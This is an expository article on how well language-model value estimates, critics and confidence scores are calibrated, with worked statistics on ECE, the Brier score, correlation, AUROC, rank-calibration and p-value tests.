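# Calibration of value and uncertainty estimates in language-model policies, and its tests by correlation and p-value

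## Value, confidence and calibration in a language model

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. Researchers apply the same standard to language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several numbers can be used to estimate how likely a model is to succeed at its task, and both people and programs act on these estimates. The statistics for checking them come largely from meteorology and medicine. Unlike researchers in those fields, a language-model researcher can also restart from the same point many times and count how often the model succeeds.

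*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model solving for the x-coordinate at which two curves have parallel tangents. After the opening steps, which are correct, a second network estimates the chance of success at 0.6, based on the problem and the partial solution. In its fourth step, the model wrongly rejects a valid solution, and the second network's estimate falls to 0.1.

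A single run cannot show whether 0.6 was a good estimate, because a 0.6 chance of a right answer also allows for a wrong one. A researcher would have to return to the point before the fourth step, let the model continue a hundred times, and count the correct answers. About sixty would support the estimate, while twenty would show that it was much too high, even though the later fall to 0.1 was in the right direction.

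### Policy, state, value and critic

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that picks the next token or action. The *state* is everything the policy has in front of it: the prompt plus all that it has generated or observed so far. The *value* of a state is the final reward to expect if the policy carries on from there:

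V(s) = E[R | s]

Here R is the final reward and E is the average over the policy's possible continuations. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability of a right answer.

Value depends on both the state and the policy, so it differs from the correctness of the work so far. A correct half-solution has a low value if the model usually makes mistakes in the second half, and a flawed one can have a high value if the model tends to catch its own mistakes. Some mistakes, though, leave the value close to zero. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, give the example of a solution that sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then builds on the wrong result. Success is plausible before the error and very unlikely after it.

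Nobody can compute the value exactly for a real language model, so developers train another network, the *critic*, to predict it, like the second network in the calculus example. They usually train it alongside the policy, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that sampled attempts receive. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, split the critic's task into identifying what earns a reward and predicting what the policy will do next. The training data help little with either, because a long attempt typically yields one reward at its end, and every state along the way gets that reward as its target.

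The purpose of the critic is to assign credit. Some training methods do without one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for instance, compares the reward of each attempt with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. A sound opening then takes the same penalty as the blunder that followed it. A critic allows finer judgements, through the *temporal-difference (TD) error*, the change in value from one step to the next plus any reward received:

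δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In the calculus example, the fourth step brings no reward and lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.1, so its TD error is −0.5. If the attempt then ends in a wrong answer, the remaining TD errors add up to −0.1. The TD errors from the fourth step onward therefore total −0.6, which is the final reward of 0 minus the estimate of 0.6 before that step. If the value estimates were exact, the TD errors at any state would average zero over the policy's own choices, because the value before a step is the average of the reward plus the next value over those choices.

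Training needs the *advantage* of a token, which *TPPO* (2026), a paper on critics for reasoning models, defines as how much better the token is than the policy's average choice in that state. A common recipe, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the TD errors with shrinking weights (leaving out any discount for delay):

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(sₜ), so the critic supplies only a baseline. When λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, so all credit comes from the critic, apart from the reward at the final step.

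### Other estimates of success

A critic is a separate network that exists mainly for training. Four other estimates come from the policy itself or from comparing models.

A *probe* is a small model that estimates a quantity from the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. Subhnil and colleagues train one kind of probe on completed attempts, labeling every step with whether the final answer was correct. After each step, the probe outputs a predicted probability that the final answer will be correct. This probability can equal the value only if the hidden states it is based on contain all the information from the text so far that bears on the outcome.

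A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so *token probabilities* are available without extra computation. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₍earlier₎). The product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which takes the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens and here gives 0.9. Neither figure is strictly the probability that the answer is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris". A model may spread its probability over both strings, and each then looks less certain than the meaning they share.

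*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model writes in its reply when a prompt asks for it. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical exchange in which the prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the model replies with the answer 42 and confidence 80. This method needs no access to the model's internals.

*Disagreement between models* is a less direct signal. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) proposes counting the tokens at which two models strongly diverge while an answer is being written. This count must be converted into a probability before its calibration can be assessed. Disagreement is useful because it can separate two situations that have the same average probability. If two models both give an answer a probability of 0.5, both are uncertain. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is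 also 0.5, but at least one of them lacks some knowledge. These two kinds of uncertainty are called *aleatoric*, which lies in the task, and *epistemic*, which lies in the model.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) observe in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that studies often treat different confidence signals as interchangeable. In principle, these signals need not agree. A model may have sensible token probabilities but state absurd confidence figures, so a calibration result means little unless the reader knows which estimate the researchers tested.

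### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate c is calibrated if Pr(success | c = p) = p for every value p that it takes. Calibration is a property of a collection of cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) illustrates it with ten cases predicted at 0.7, of which seven turn out right. The outcome of a single case is either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), so a prediction of 0.7 cannot match it.

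*Discrimination* is the ability of an estimate to rank successes above failures, regardless of its scale. An estimate can easily have either calibration or discrimination without the other, as these invented data show. Three estimators, named for their behaviour, each predict success on the same ten problems.

| Problem | Outcome | Matched | Inflated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
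| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | right | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Matched is perfectly calibrated on these data, since four of the five problems at 0.8 came out right and one of the five at 0.2. Constant is also perfectly calibrated, since half of all the problems came out right, but it can't distinguish one problem from another. Inflated ranks the problems in the same order as Matched, so it discriminates equally well, but the problems it puts at 0.7 have a success rate of only 0.2. *Calibration*, an article on clinical prediction models, describes the same pattern in risk estimates that are too high for all patients, including those who never have the event.

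### The measures

A *reliability diagram* sorts predictions into bins and plots the observed success rate of each bin against its average prediction. Calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal and overconfident ones below it. Both points for Inflated, at (0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8), lie below the diagonal.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between prediction and success rate, with each bin weighted by its size:

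ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) · |success rate − average prediction|

Matched and Constant have an ECE of 0. Inflated has gaps of 0.5 and 0.1 in bins of equal size, so its ECE is 0.3. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. An estimator that swapped the 0.8s and 0.2s of Matched would have an ECE of 0.6 with two bins, but 0 with a single bin, where its errors would cancel.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, with outcomes coded as 1 or 0:

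BS = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better. Matched scores 0.16, Constant 0.25 and Inflated 0.29, so Inflated, which ranks cases well, does worse than Constant, which always predicts the average success rate. The score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For Inflated, that is 0.13 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.29. Matched has the same credit but no penalty, so its score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

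*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

*Spearman correlation* is the Pearson formula applied to ranks, so it depends only on order. Both correlations between prediction and outcome are 0.6 for Matched, and they are also 0.6 for Inflated because correlation does not depend on scale. Both are undefined for Constant because the formula would divide by zero.

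*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The ten problems give 25 pairs of one success and one failure. Matched orders 16 of them correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong, for an AUROC of 0.8. Inflated also has an AUROC of 0.8, and Constant has 0.5, the same as random guessing.

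All of these figures would change with another ten problems. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true quantity in at least 95% of repeated samples. For four successes in five, the standard exact method gives a range from 0.28 to 0.99, which rules out very little. When no formula is available, researchers use the *bootstrap*. They draw many new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, recompute the measure on each and take the interval from the spread of the results.

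A *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test starts from, such as "no association" or "perfect calibration". The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. For example, Inflated gave 0.7 to five problems. If each had a 0.7 chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of at most one success would be 0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.03. This figure is often misread as the probability that the estimator is calibrated.

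### What a wrong estimate costs

In training, the harm from a critic's errors depends on how much its estimates affect the credit given to each step. When λ is 1, the critic is only a baseline, and *Le Critique* (2026), another paper on critics for language models, notes that an imperfect baseline leaves the policy's updates correct on average, though possibly noisier. As λ falls, the critic's errors bias the credit itself. A critic whose estimate drops after a sound step then trains the policy away from that step. How the error varies across states matters as well as its size. If the critic's estimate is 0.2 too high in every state, the excess cancels out of each TD error except the last. If the estimate is too high only after one kind of step, such as a long-winded restatement of the problem, training with a low λ will encourage that step.

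Search programs use value estimates to decide which partial solutions to extend and which to drop. The estimates only need to rank well if the program is picking the best of several continuations of one problem. They must also be on the right scale if it applies a fixed cut-off or chooses which problem gets more computing time. Dropping partial solutions is safe only if the test for dropping them never rejects one that could still lead to a correct answer, and learned value models generally don't guarantee this, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

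Inflated confidence can make a system answer when it should abstain, or give no answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention counts zero, so that answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.5. A system that relies on Matched answers five of the ten problems and earns three points, while one that relies on Inflated answers all ten and earns zero. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would fix this completely, since the ranking is intact, but someone must first discover that the system gets only one in five problems right when Inflated gives 0.7.

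The decision to ask a human works in a similar way, except that the cut-off depends on the person's own error rate. If an expert solves 60% of such problems and her time is free, the system should hand over any problem it expects to solve less often than that. Matched sends her the last five problems and ends up with about seven right answers in all, while Inflated sends her none and ends up with five. Lin and colleagues point out that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the case over, and a single probability of success, even a calibrated one, does not distinguish the two. In systems that chain a planner, a retriever and an executor, there may be no person watching, and a confident mistake in the plan passes directly to the later steps.

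## What a correlation with error can and cannot show

Researchers often check an estimate of success by correlating it with what happened and reporting the coefficient with a p-value. A perfectly calibrated estimator can have a correlation that looks mediocre. Matched, the perfectly calibrated estimator in the ten-problem example, scored exactly 0.6, and no calibrated estimator with the same spread of predictions could have scored higher on those problems.

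### The correlation of a calibrated estimate

Let V be the estimate and R the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If V is calibrated, E[R | V] = V. Averaging over all cases gives E[R] = E[V]. Multiplying by V before averaging gives E[VR] = E[V²]. The covariance is therefore

Cov(V, R) = E[VR] − E[V]·E[R] = E[V²] − E[V]² = Var(V)

and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

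r = Var(V) / (sd(V) · sd(R)) = sd(V) / sd(R)

Matched predicted either 0.8 or 0.2, always 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so sd(V) was 0.3. Half the answers were correct, so sd(R) was 0.5, and sd(V)/sd(R) was 0.6. Correlating V with error (1 − R) instead of success (R) changes only the sign of the correlation.

A calibrated estimator can reach a correlation of 1 only if every prediction is 0 or 1, which requires a task without randomness. If the true values of the states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect predictor has a correlation of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.83. Both figures fall further when the true values are closer together. If half the states have a true value of 0.6 and half 0.4, a perfect predictor has sd(V) = 0.1 and sd(R) = 0.5, so r = 0.2. A random success then has a 60% chance of coming from the better states, and a random failure has a 60% chance of coming from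 the worse ones. The success therefore ranks above the failure in 36% of pairs and ties with it in 48%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.60.

Now take an overconfident predictor that gives 0.99 where the true value is 0.6 and 0.97 where it is 0.4.

| | Perfect predictor | Overconfident predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction where the true value is 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Prediction where the true value is 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
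| Correlation with outcome | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| p-value with 50 cases | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| p-value with 400 cases | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Average distance from the true value | 0 | 0.48 |

The p-values are for a sample correlation of exactly 0.2. They are calculated from t = r·√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)], which is 1.41 for 50 cases and 4.07 for 400. The null hypothesis is that there is no association. The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent, and successive steps of one attempt are not.

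A researcher with 50 cases would find no significant association for a flawless predictor, but with 400 she would find strong evidence of one for a predictor that forecasts near-certain success and is wrong half the time. More data would only make that p-value smaller. The test can show whether the estimates carry any information about the outcomes. Checking whether they are the right size requires a test whose null hypothesis is perfect calibration.

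The identity also means that the correlation can reveal some miscalibration. A calibrated estimator's covariance with R equals its variance, so its true correlation must be positive if its estimates vary. A correlation reliably at or below zero is therefore evidence of miscalibration. More generally, a researcher can compare r with sd(V)/sd(R), since the two are equal for a calibrated estimator. For the overconfident predictor the ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, a tenth of the observed correlation, so its predictions ought to vary ten times as much as they do. This comparison cannot detect predictions that are too high by a constant amount. A predictor that gave 0.8 and 0.6 for these states would pass despite being 0.2 too high on both, so the researcher must also compare the average prediction with the success rate.

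Meteorologists worked this out decades ago. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, split a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple baseline forecast, into a correlation term and penalties for bias. When the baseline is the average outcome, the split is

Skill = r² − (r − sd(V)/sd(R))² − ((mean V − mean R)/sd(R))²

For the perfect predictor both penalties are zero, and the skill is 0.04. For the overconfident one it is 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.92, or about −0.91, much worse than predicting 0.5 every time. Murphy and Epstein concluded that the squared correlation measures potential skill, which is the skill a forecaster would have after removing both biases, not actual skill. According to forecasting lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, a record of past forecasts makes the average bias easy to correct, and sometimes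 the second penalty too, but a lack of correlation is the hardest of the three faults to improve.

### Predicted error sizes

Much of the argument over correlation comes from chemistry and computer vision, where a model predicts a number and an uncertainty σ, the likely size of its error. The uncertainties are calibrated if the errors of predictions with a given σ have that standard deviation. The usual check is the Spearman correlation between σ and the absolute error.

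This correlation can be weak even when the uncertainties are perfect. One simulation used uncertainties that rose in small steps from near zero, and drew a single error for each from a normal distribution with that uncertainty as its standard deviation. The Spearman correlation in one run was 0.55. In chemical data the largest uncertainties are often only about three times the smallest, and over a range of that width, from 0.5 to 1.5, the correlation was 0.31. Averaging 100 errors at each uncertainty raised the correlation over the full range to 0.99.

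A prediction with a large uncertainty can still have a small error. Of two predictions with uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.5, the second has the larger error only 63% of the time. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, calls the relation asymmetric because a small uncertainty should come with a small error, but a small error can come with any uncertainty. He thinks this makes tests that compare the ranking of uncertainties with the ranking of errors much less useful. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, concludes that the target for the correlation cannot be 1. He argues that without another target, researchers should not use the coefficient to validate or compare methods.

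The correlation between uncertainty and error depends on the test set as well as the estimator. In one toy example, a network learned the curve y = x³ from noisy points with x between −4 and 4, and predicted its own uncertainty. On new points from the same range, the correlation was 0.05. On points from −6 to 6, a third of them outside the training range, it was 0.65 for the same network. The wider test set had a larger gap between easy and hard cases, which made them easier to rank.

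### Simulating the correlation to expect

Chemists have proposed replacing the unreachable target of 1 with the correlation that the model's own uncertainties imply. The procedure has four steps.

1. Keep the predicted uncertainties, and for each one draw a random error from a normal distribution with that standard deviation.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation between the uncertainties and the sizes of these simulated errors.
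3. Repeat both steps, typically 1,000 times, and record the mean and spread of the results.
4. Compare the correlation observed with the real errors against that mean.

For the toy network on its training range, the simulation gives an expected correlation of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The observed correlation of 0.05 is too low for the narrow test set alone to explain, so the network has a real fault. Its uncertainties are too large near the edges of the range. On the wider test set, the observed correlation matches the expected 0.65.

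The comparison can show that the model with the higher raw correlation has the worse-calibrated uncertainties, as it did for two networks of similar accuracy that predicted how much energy it takes to remove an electron from various metal compounds. The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.41 for the first network and 0.22 for the second, while the simulated values were 0.56 ± 0.05 and 0.27 ± 0.06. The second network therefore did about as well as its uncertainties allowed, but the first fell short. A plot of actual against predicted error sizes also showed that the first network's largest uncertainties were far too large.

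If the observed correlation is below the simulated one, the predicted uncertainties usually vary more than the errors warrant or are poorly ordered. If it is above, they vary too little. The method cannot detect uncertainties that are all too large or too small by the same factor, because doubling every uncertainty, for example, doubles every simulated error and leaves all the ranks and both correlations unchanged.

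Pernot also objects that the earlier procedure treats the observed correlation as a fixed number, although another test set would have given a different one. He prefers to bootstrap the observed value and check whether the simulated mean falls inside the resulting interval. His more serious objection, to step 1, is that the errors may not follow a normal distribution. He advises running the simulation twice, once with normal errors and once with a distribution that produces more extreme errors. If the two expected values differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the statistic is unfit for validation. He applied this test to nine published datasets of physical and chemical predictions, having already rejected normal errors for all of them, and found the correlation too sensitive to the assumed distribution.

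This second objection doesn't apply when the outcome is either right or wrong. A predicted probability of 0.97 fixes the distribution of the outcome, 1 in 97% of cases and 0 in the rest, so a researcher can simulate outcomes without guessing the distribution's shape. For the overconfident predictor of the previous example, simulated outcomes would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the expected correlation would be 0.01/0.14, or 0.07. The observed correlation of 0.2 is well above that, and 400 cases would be enough to detect the difference. Comparing the predicted success rate of 98% with the actual rate of 50% would reveal the overconfidence more quickly.

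### The dispute over Spearman correlation

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, go further than Pernot and advise against Spearman correlation for this purpose altogether. They generated data from known formulas so they could score the true distribution alongside two trained models. Even the true distribution had a Spearman correlation of 0.01 when the noise was constant and 0.03 when it varied. The coefficient was also unstable on small test sets and went to zero as the test set grew.

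The first figure is expected, since constant noise leaves nothing to rank. The second is hard to believe. The standard deviation of the noise in that dataset ranged from 0 to 0.4, and errors drawn from the stated formula should have a rank correlation of about 0.5 with it. The paper also reports a Spearman correlation of −0.04 for an ensemble of five networks on data with two branches, even though the ensemble's ordering of its errors was almost perfect by the paper's preferred measure (0.007, where 0 is ideal). A nearly perfect ordering should give a correlation close to 1. The most likely explanation is a mistake in computing the ranks. If so, the drift to zero is little evidence about the coefficient itself.

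Their recommended substitute, the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), also has a target that no uncertainty estimate can reach. To compute it, a researcher removes the most uncertain cases one by one and tracks the average error of the rest, then repeats this by removing the cases with the largest actual errors, and measures the area between the two curves. Matching the second curve would require predicting each random error. With constant noise, the true distribution scored 0.59 instead of 0. Pernot's argument about the target is the better reason for caution with Spearman, and it counts against AUSE too.

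Rank measures ignore scale, which is useful when the scale is arbitrary or easy to correct. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses Spearman correlation for this reason, to isolate how informative the uncertainties are, and checks their size with a separate measure. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. A score can pick out risky answers without being a calibrated probability, as long as wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty than right ones.

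If a system abstains on the tenth of questions it is least sure of, only the order of its uncertainty estimates determines which questions those are. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared AUROC with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. The two measures ranked the uncertainty methods almost identically. An earlier study it cites found Spearman correlations of 0.9, 0.96 and 0.98 between the two measures on three question sets, and another found an average of 0.96 over four. AUROC is therefore a fair guide to how well an estimate will work for rejecting a fixed share of answers, but not for applying a fixed cut-off.

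In practice, a confidence measure can rank answers well and still be badly scaled. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions and used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence. The AUROC was 0.825, but the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.25.

Repeated outcomes remove much of the noise that keeps these correlations low. If a researcher samples n continuations from each state and uses the average reward in place of a single result, the correlation of a perfect predictor becomes

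r = √[Var(V) / (Var(V) + E[V(1 − V)]/n)]

For the states at 0.6 and 0.4, the highest possible correlation rises from 0.2 with one continuation per state to 0.71 with 24 and 0.90 with 100. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reduces the noise in a similar way. It uses single right-or-wrong labels for ECE and AUROC, but computes the Spearman correlation between predicted uncertainties and calibrated target uncertainties, which can reach 1. Neither using more continuations nor using calibrated targets makes the correlation sensitive to scale. With 100 continuations per state, the predictor that gives these states 0.99 and 0.97 also scores 0.90.

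### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose a standard between ranking and calibration to compare uncertainty measures that have no common scale. Some measures lie between 0 and 1, while semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, could exceed 100 in their data. ECE can't be used on such values because it requires probabilities. AUROC works on any scale, but it requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. Researchers often grade long answers by their similarity to a reference text, then choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as right. In tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, an uncertainty measure based on token probabilities looked worse than its rivals with a cut-off below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8.

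An uncertainty measure is *rank-calibrated* if higher uncertainty always goes with lower average correctness. Write reg(u) for the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. If reg falls steadily as u rises, then an answer in the lowest tenth by uncertainty is also in the highest tenth by expected correctness. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average departure from this match:

RCE = E | Pr(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − Pr(U′ ≤ U) |

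Here U is the uncertainty of one random answer and U′ that of another. To estimate the error from data, Huang and colleagues sort the answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size and compute the average correctness of each bin. For each bin, they find the share of other bins that are at least as correct and the share that are no more uncertain. The estimate is the average absolute difference between these two shares. Suppose three bins, in order of rising uncertainty, have average correctness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The first bin has shares of 0 and 0. The second has 1 and ½, because both other bins are more correct but only one is less uncertain. The third has ½ and 1. The absolute differences are 0, ½ and ½, so the estimated error is ⅓.

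A perfect predictor has an RCE of 0 however much chance the task involves, whereas chance limits its correlation with single outcomes. For the states at 0.6 and 0.4, the perfect predictor has an AUROC of only 0.60 but an RCE of 0. The overconfident predictor also has an RCE of 0, since its higher prediction goes with the higher success rate. Huang and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong outcomes, an uncertainty measure with zero RCE can be turned into a calibrated probability by a single order-preserving conversion (one that maps lower uncertainty to higher confidence). For the overconfident predictor, the conversion replaces 0.99 with 0.6 and 0.97 with 0.4, but finding those replacement values requires data.

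They also prove that the sizes of RCE and ECE are unrelated. For any two numbers above 0 and up to ½, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. Confidence scores that vary continuously but carry no information have an RCE of ½, but their ECE may be small if they lie near the overall success rate. A low RCE doesn't prove useful discrimination either, because by the formula an estimator that gives every answer the same uncertainty has an RCE of 0.

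On the TriviaQA question set, the measure based on token probabilities had an RCE of 0.038 for GPT-3.5-turbo, while one based on the distance between sampled answers had an RCE of 0.151. Methods that rescale scores without changing their order cannot lower the RCE. Huang and colleagues therefore used histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average correctness of its bin and so can change the order of the bins. In one TriviaQA setting, this cut the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.209 to 0.047. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) later applied RCE to automatically written radiology reports. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse the statistical behaviour of the binned estimate, so small differences between RCE figures deserve little weight.

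### Correlations under the name of calibration

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, divide calibration measures into error-based measures (ECE and the Brier score) and correlation-based measures (Spearman and Pearson correlation, AUROC and RCE). They note that correlation-based measures do not need confidence and correctness to be on a common scale, and that some authors call what they measure "relative confidence".

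By their own definition of calibration, which is the usual one, the predictor that gives 0.99 and 0.97 is miscalibrated by 0.48 on average, yet none of the four correlation-based measures can distinguish it from the perfect one. The same problem arises in the survey's motivating example, a model that is 95% confident in the diagnosis of a rare disease when 40% would be appropriate. If the model inflated all its confidences without changing their order, every rank measure would stay the same. The measures also differ in which predictors score as ideal. A perfect value estimate has an RCE of 0, but its correlation with single outcomes may be 0.2.

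The label causes most trouble when researchers use a correlation to judge a calibration method. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), on models that predict the energies of atoms, describes higher Spearman values as desirable for evaluating calibration schemes, with 1 as perfect agreement. But many common schemes preserve the order of the estimates, so one could remove the whole error by changing 0.99 and 0.97 to 0.6 and 0.4 and leave the Spearman correlation unchanged. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025), which trains language models to state a confidence that matches their token probabilities, handles this better. It reports Spearman correlation but notes that the coefficient does not measure whether the two quantities are equal, and it adds the average absolute difference between them.

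The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, following Murphy, lists bias, association and accuracy as separate attributes of a weather forecast. It gives the correlation coefficient as an example of a measure of association.

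## Significance tests for calibration

A small p-value counts in favor of an estimate in a correlation test but against it in a calibration test. In the usual correlation test, the null hypothesis is that the estimate has no association with the outcome, so a small p-value is evidence of an association. In a calibration test, the null hypothesis is that the predictions equal the true success rates, so a small p-value is evidence of miscalibration.

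| | Test of association | Test of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The estimate has no association with success | At every prediction p, the success rate is p |
| Small p-value | The estimate carries some information | The probabilities are wrong somewhere |
| Large p-value | The data do not reveal a signal, but there may be one | The data do not reveal a fault, but there may be one |

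With enough data, the predictor that gave 0.99 and 0.97 to states worth 0.6 and 0.4 would have a small p-value on both tests. A report that a model's confidence was "significant at p < 0.001" is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows the null hypothesis.

It is easy to read too much into a large p-value, partly because papers on calibration often use "accept" when a test fails to reject. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), which proposes an audit of language-model confidence, warns that neither passing the audit nor having a low calibration error establishes that a model is safe for high-stakes use.

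### One group of answers

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a group of answers, and 74% of them are right. If the model is calibrated and the answers are independent, the share of right answers among n has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/n). The observed share is therefore

z = (0.74 − 0.80) / √(0.16/n)

standard deviations from its expected value. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large in either direction.

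| Answers | Right | z | p-value | 95% interval for the gap (prediction minus success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | −1.06 | 0.29 | −0.041 to 0.196 |
| 200 | 148 | −2.12 | 0.03 | 0.004 to 0.125 |
| 5,000 | 3,700 | −10.6 | far below 0.001 | 0.048 to 0.072 |

The observed gap is 0.06 in every row, and only the number of answers changes. With 50 answers, the data are compatible with perfect calibration, but also with a prediction that is almost 0.2 too high.

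A test's *power* is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a given fault exists. If the true success rate is 74%, a test at the usual 0.05 threshold has a power of only about 21% with 50 answers and 56% with 200.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses the same kind of binomial test on predicted intervals, counting how often the true value falls inside them. In one example, the same calibration curve stays within the limits for 50 cases but falls outside the limits for 500. The paper also plots samples of ten cases from a perfectly calibrated model. Some of the curves lie entirely on the cautious side of the diagonal, and others dip to the overconfident side.

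### Why a perfect model has an ECE above zero

Testing a whole set of predictions is harder because the usual summary, ECE, tends to be above zero in a finite sample even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Chance leaves some bins with too many successes and others with too few, and these deviations don't cancel because ECE averages absolute gaps.

In a bin of n cases with a true success rate of p, chance alone makes the observed rate differ from p by about 0.8·√(p(1 − p)/n) on average. For 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and sorted into ten bins of 20, the expected ECE is about 0.07, and about one dataset in twenty would give more than 0.10. The expected ECE falls to about 0.02 with 2,000 cases in ten bins, and rises to about 0.10 if the original 200 are sorted into 20 bins.

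Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias under realistic conditions. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence scores and success rates of ten image classifiers, then generated artificial data from those curves. They knew the curves' true calibration error, so they could compare it with the average estimate from many simulated datasets. The upward bias grew as the true error shrank and was largest for perfectly calibrated models.

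Binning also biases ECE downward, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin partly cancel, and more data does not fix this. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius et al., 2019) proves that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the estimate never exceeds the true error and is often below it. ECE therefore tends to be too high in small samples and too low in very large ones.

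Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width. They also proposed using the largest number of bins for which the success rate still rises from each bin to the next. They then used calibration error to choose among three methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities. Using ordinary ECE, they chose the best method for three of ten classifiers, and using their own version, they chose it for seven. But for perfectly calibrated models, an older estimator that subtracts the expected contribution of chance had less bias than theirs.

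Small samples are common in work on language models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's calibration at different amounts of reasoning, with about 40 to 50 usable responses per condition. The ECE was 0.050 with medium reasoning and 0.044 with none. The paper says these values cannot be distinguished, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.049 in the medium condition. It calls the sample size the minimum for a stable ECE, but even that seems too small, because a perfectly calibrated model that assigned a confidence of 0.9 to each of 45 answers would have an expected ECE of about 0.036 from chance alone.

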